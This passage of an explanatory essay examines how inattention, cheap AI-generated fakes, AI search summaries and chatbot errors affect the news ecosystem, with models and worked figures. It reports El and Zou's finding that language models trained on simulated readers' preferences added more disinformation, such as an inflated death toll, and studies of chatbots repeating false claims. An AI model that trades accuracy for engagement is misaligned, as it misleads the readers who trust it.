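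If this view is right, inattention to accuracy does most people little harm because they see few falsehoods. They are careless in feeds that are mostly true, as Danenberg and Fudenberg's model predicts. Reducing false news would then mean dealing with a small group of heavy sharers and the publishers who supply them. Reminders about accuracy might do little, since it is unclear how many of these sharers are inattentive rather than committed to what they share.

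Allen, Watts and Rand conclude from the small audience for false news that accurate material that gives a false impression is the larger danger. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* presents their argument that a true story about a rare death after vaccination did far more damage than an invented one about microchips.

On this view, inattention matters a great deal, but thinking about accuracy is not enough to overcome it. A reader who asks whether the Tribune headline is true will correctly decide that it is, and sharing it would count as a success under sharing discernment, a measure that credits people for sharing true stories. It would be more useful to ask how often such deaths happen and whether anyone knows the cause. The reminders that worked for Enke and for Graeber and colleagues prompted people to think about missing information and about reliability, but neither experiment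 tested people scrolling through news.

Accurate but misleading stories are also much harder to identify than false ones. Reporters had good reason to cover an unexplained death after a new vaccine, and hiding the report could make people more suspicious. David Rand suggests that headline writers ask themselves whether a headline is likely to "cause inaccurate perceptions", which leaves the decision with publishers. But publishers who earn money from clicks gain by leaving out the uncertainty.

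Falsehoods might also do harm by making people doubt everything. Participants in the surveys that Pfänder and Altay combined leaned towards scepticism. In the white wine experiment, people who saw only a headline felt very slightly more overwhelmed by information about cancer than those who read the article. Neither result shows that false news was the cause.

Lost trust could still do harm because true stories are far more common than false ones. Suppose that 2.5 of every 100 stories a reader sees are false, about the share of Facebook clicks that went to fake and hyperpartisan sites. If warnings about false news made the reader 5 percentage points less likely to believe each story, true or false, the reader would reject about 4.9 more true stories and 0.1 more false ones. Accuracy prompts seem to pose less of this risk, since they barely changed how often people shared true headlines.

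## Does AI make inattention costlier or checking cheaper?

Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, can produce a fake news story in seconds. It can also check a claim against reliable sources just as quickly. The effect on readers depends on how many use AI to check stories and how many use it to get answers without opening a story.

### When invented stories cost almost nothing

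In the earlier example, an invented article that cost $20 in labor needed 4,000 views to break even. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, 20 views are enough. At least one pro-Kremlin site has already published more articles as its operators have turned to AI, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025) models how the supply of true stories changes when false ones become cheaper to produce. Publishers earn money from visits and can produce both true and false stories. A fraction ω of readers recognise false stories without effort and ignore them, while the rest cannot tell the difference and read everything. Producing a false story costs a fraction θ of what a true one costs.

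Suppose that all stories are true and a publisher considers adding a false one. Only readers who can't spot it will read it, so if all readers value news equally, it earns 1 − ω times as much as another true story would. It also costs θ times as much. The false story is therefore worth producing if θ is less than 1 − ω, and all stories stay true only if

ω + θ ≥ 1.

Below that threshold, the fraction of new stories that are false is

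P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much more people read when there are more stories. If σ is 0.5, four times as many stories double the time that people spend reading. The table uses that value, takes the cost curve from Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's own charts, and assumes that 60% of readers can spot false stories. It sets the original output of true stories at 100.

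| Cost of a false story, compared with a true one | Stories that are false | True stories produced | False stories produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 35% | 35% | 85 | 45 |
| 30% | 59% | 72 | 102 |
| 10% | 97% | 31 | 1,100 |

True stories become scarcer because false ones take up some readers' time and some of publishers' capacity. AI could also change the fraction of readers who can spot falsehoods (ω), either by making falsehoods harder to spot or by helping readers spot them. If AI cuts the relative cost of a false story from 40% to 10%, all stories stay true only if that fraction rises from 60% to 90%. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to lower it, partly because people do not use AI to verify everything they read.

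The last row of the table is not a forecast. It implies that readers who can't spot falsehoods would spend more than three times as long reading, but feeds already contain more than anyone can read, so most extra falsehoods would probably compete with one another for the same reading time. The model also gives publishers no reputation to lose and fixes the number of careful readers, whereas readers who can choose how much attention to pay would look more closely as falsehoods multiplied, at least until they gave up on sharing.

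AI also makes stories cheaper to personalise. In the misinformation game, a publisher gets more engagement with falsehoods by timing them to each reader's habits, but few news sites can do this. Capozza and colleagues note that generative AI makes it feasible to rewrite an article for each reader, so a publisher could adjust what each person sees without relying on a platform's algorithm.

### Training AI to win an audience

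Publishers can also train AI on whatever gets the most engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects accuracy in Qwen and Llama, two small language models that anyone can download and modify. Each model wrote pairs of social media posts about 1,024 news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers, based on descriptions of different people, who chose the post they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning posts and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the simulated readers' comments.

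With the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, according to another AI model that compared them with the articles. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% increase. One article said that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80.

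Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but the proportion with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. El and Zou found more consistent results for election campaign statements, where disinformation rose in all four cases, from 5–6% to 6.4–7.2%, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

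Like people who don't check, the simulated readers saw only the posts, so they could not compare them with the articles and mark down a false detail. El and Zou did not include readers who could check, so the experiment doesn't show whether such readers would have kept the posts accurate.

Real people didn't judge the posts either. El and Zou did show Llama's product descriptions to human participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That is some evidence that simulated readers approximate shoppers reasonably well, but it doesn't show that people would engage more with a post that exaggerates a death toll. Like the freelancers whom Serra-Garcia paid for clicks, Qwen rarely contradicted its material, and under 5% of its posts contained disinformation.

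### Answers in place of articles

Many people now encounter AI through search engines. Since 2024, Google has placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many results pages, with links to some of its sources.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affect visits to other websites. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random subset, the extension removed the summary and moved the other results up. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

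| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to another website | 72% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the summaries cut clicks by 39.8%, compared with 38% in an earlier draft. When searches did not trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should have if the summaries caused the difference. Only summaries at the very top of the page reduced clicks.

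Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was smaller, roughly 16% of clicks. People did not search more to make up for it, and those who clicked through were no more engaged with the sites they reached. They rated search no easier or better with summaries than without. These ratings measure satisfaction, which can differ from how much people learned or whether it was correct. Capozza and colleagues mention an experiment by Cho and others in which AI summaries helped people take in Wall Street Journal articles, so a summary can be useful to readers when the publisher adds it to its own page.

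Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. They found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary. People ended their browsing session after 26% of these visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. The 1% is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and only the next page each person opened. Even if the true figure were five times as high, readers would still be taking about 95% of summaries on trust.

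Some of what readers take on trust from AI summaries has no support in the cited sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 popular searches run in spring 2026 and splits the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%, although software may have failed to retrieve the full text of some pages. On average, a summary with ten claims would therefore contain about one that its sources do not support.

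Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were more credible on average than the other sites on the first page of results, but their credibility had little to do with whether the summary reported them correctly. A reader who sees a respected newspaper among the links might reasonably check less carefully, just as people rely on a familiar newspaper's name in print. In an AI summary, though, the name shows only where the information is supposed to come from, and no editor at that newspaper has approved the wording.

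### How often AI gets the news wrong

Error rates for AI answers about the news vary widely, mainly because researchers ask different questions and count different things as errors. One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in 45% of them, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

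More recent tests still find frequent errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive civic subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

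NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But the chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024, and they declined none in 2025. Among only the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%. About half of the overall rise therefore came from answering questions they would previously have declined.

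Refusals can also count as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive.

### Asking a chatbot whether a story is true

People who doubt a story could ask a chatbot instead of searching the web. Earlier experiments found that searching can make false stories more believable. In August 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard compared the two methods. They wrote 30 questions that treated a false claim from Chinese, Iranian or Russian propaganda as true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

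In NPR's test of foreign propaganda claims, chatbots failed to challenge the claim in 12 of 180 answers (7%) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, although Google's mostly got the claims right. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still gave useful context.

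This test is realistic in that people who already believe a false claim will often ask about it as if it were true. But it is easier than ordinary checking. Every question contained a falsehood, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Most stories in a real feed are true, and wrongly rejecting them also does damage.

In the worked example from earlier, where 5% of stories are false and sharing is worth 1 for a true story and −2 for a false one, a complete check is not worth its cost. Suppose that asking a chatbot costs 0.02 and catches 90% of false stories. The check now saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.09, more than four times its cost. But if the chatbot also rejects a fraction f of true stories, the reader loses 0.95 × f by not sharing them. The check is worthwhile only if

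0.09 − 0.02 − 0.95f > 0,

that is, if the chatbot wrongly rejects fewer than about 7% of true stories. A test made up entirely of false claims can't show whether it does.

Chatbots are also less reliable on the stories readers most need help with. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false narratives that reliable outlets had barely covered. AI models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. A false story that broke an hour ago usually won't have been fact-checked yet, which is also a problem for somebody who searches the web. Even a published fact-check doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will answer correctly. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the material.

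Chatbots may also help people learn about a subject before they meet a doubtful story about it. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Luettgau and others in which people researched political topics by either talking to an AI or searching Google. Both groups gained about the same amount of political knowledge. But everyone in the experiment was told to do some research, which inattentive readers skip.

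A platform could get around this by having AI check stories before anyone asks. Capozza and colleagues point out that a language model trained on experts' ratings can score every article for reliability at almost no cost. The platform could then rank stories by quality, so readers would benefit without having to notice a label. The scores would reproduce the judgments and mistakes of whoever rated the training examples. Platforms may also have little financial reason to use the scores, since hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in an experiment that Capozza and colleagues cite.

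### Who pays for the reporting behind the answers

An AI system that summarises or checks the news depends on the work of reporters and fact-checkers. If readers get the answer from the AI without visiting the publishers that employ them, those publishers earn less. Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages that Google's summaries cite carry advertisements, which pay only if someone opens the page.

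Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet include these lost visits in their model. With the values used in the table above, the output of true stories at first falls in proportion to visits, so losing 16% of visits cuts it by 16%. The long-run effect depends on the existing stock of information, because reporters build on what others have found out. If the stock falls too low, new reporting becomes so expensive compared with its value that nobody produces any. The market for human reporting can also collapse in Chan's model if AI companies ignore their own future need for it and send publishers too few readers.

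Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that AI's errors now protect publishers, since people who can't fully rely on an AI answer still have a reason to visit the source. A more accurate chatbot would make news easier to check, but it would also remove that reason and leave less money for future reporting. However, people already visit the sources so rarely that errors can't be protecting publishers very much.

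Publishers can block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Capozza and colleagues summarise research by Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, who found that publishers that do this are more likely than others to be large, factually reliable and politically centrist to left-leaning. The news that remains available to services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity is therefore less reliable and leans further right. Suppose an AI service draws on 100 news sites, 60 of them reliable. If half of the reliable sites and a tenth of the others block it, 30 reliable sites and 36 others remain, and the reliable proportion falls from 60% to 45%.

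Each publisher that blocks an AI service may be acting sensibly, since it keeps some readers who would otherwise have settled for a summary. But people who keep using the service get worse answers, and most of them will not notice because they don't open the sources. Zhou and colleagues also found that the blocked visits go mostly to the largest of the remaining sites. Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers for their articles, would keep reliable sources available and replace some of the lost income.

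### Trust after learning about fakes

AI-made images and articles could harm accurate publishers even if few readers are fooled, because readers may begin to doubt everything. Campante, Durante and others tested this in a 2025 experiment that taught readers to identify AI-generated images. Capozza and colleagues report that the lesson lowered trust in news generally, including in outlets unconnected to such images.

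Lower trust did not drive readers away from good sources. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite the same research as evidence that concern about AI-generated misinformation increases demand for the most trusted outlets. Demand for an outlet can rise even as trust in it falls. Suppose a reader thinks 90% of stories in an established newspaper are true, and 70% of those on an unfamiliar site. After a lesson about AI fakes, the estimates fall to 85% and 50%. The newspaper's lead has grown from 20 points to 35, so the reader has more reason to choose it over the site.

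If fakes become common and readers respond by returning to names they trust, a reputation for accuracy becomes more valuable as falsehoods get cheaper to produce. This gives publishers a reason to be accurate that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave out of their main model, where printing falsehoods today does not reduce a publisher's later earnings. The benefit goes to publishers that already have such a reputation. A new local site that reports accurately would look to worried readers much like a site full of AI inventions, and would lose readers too.
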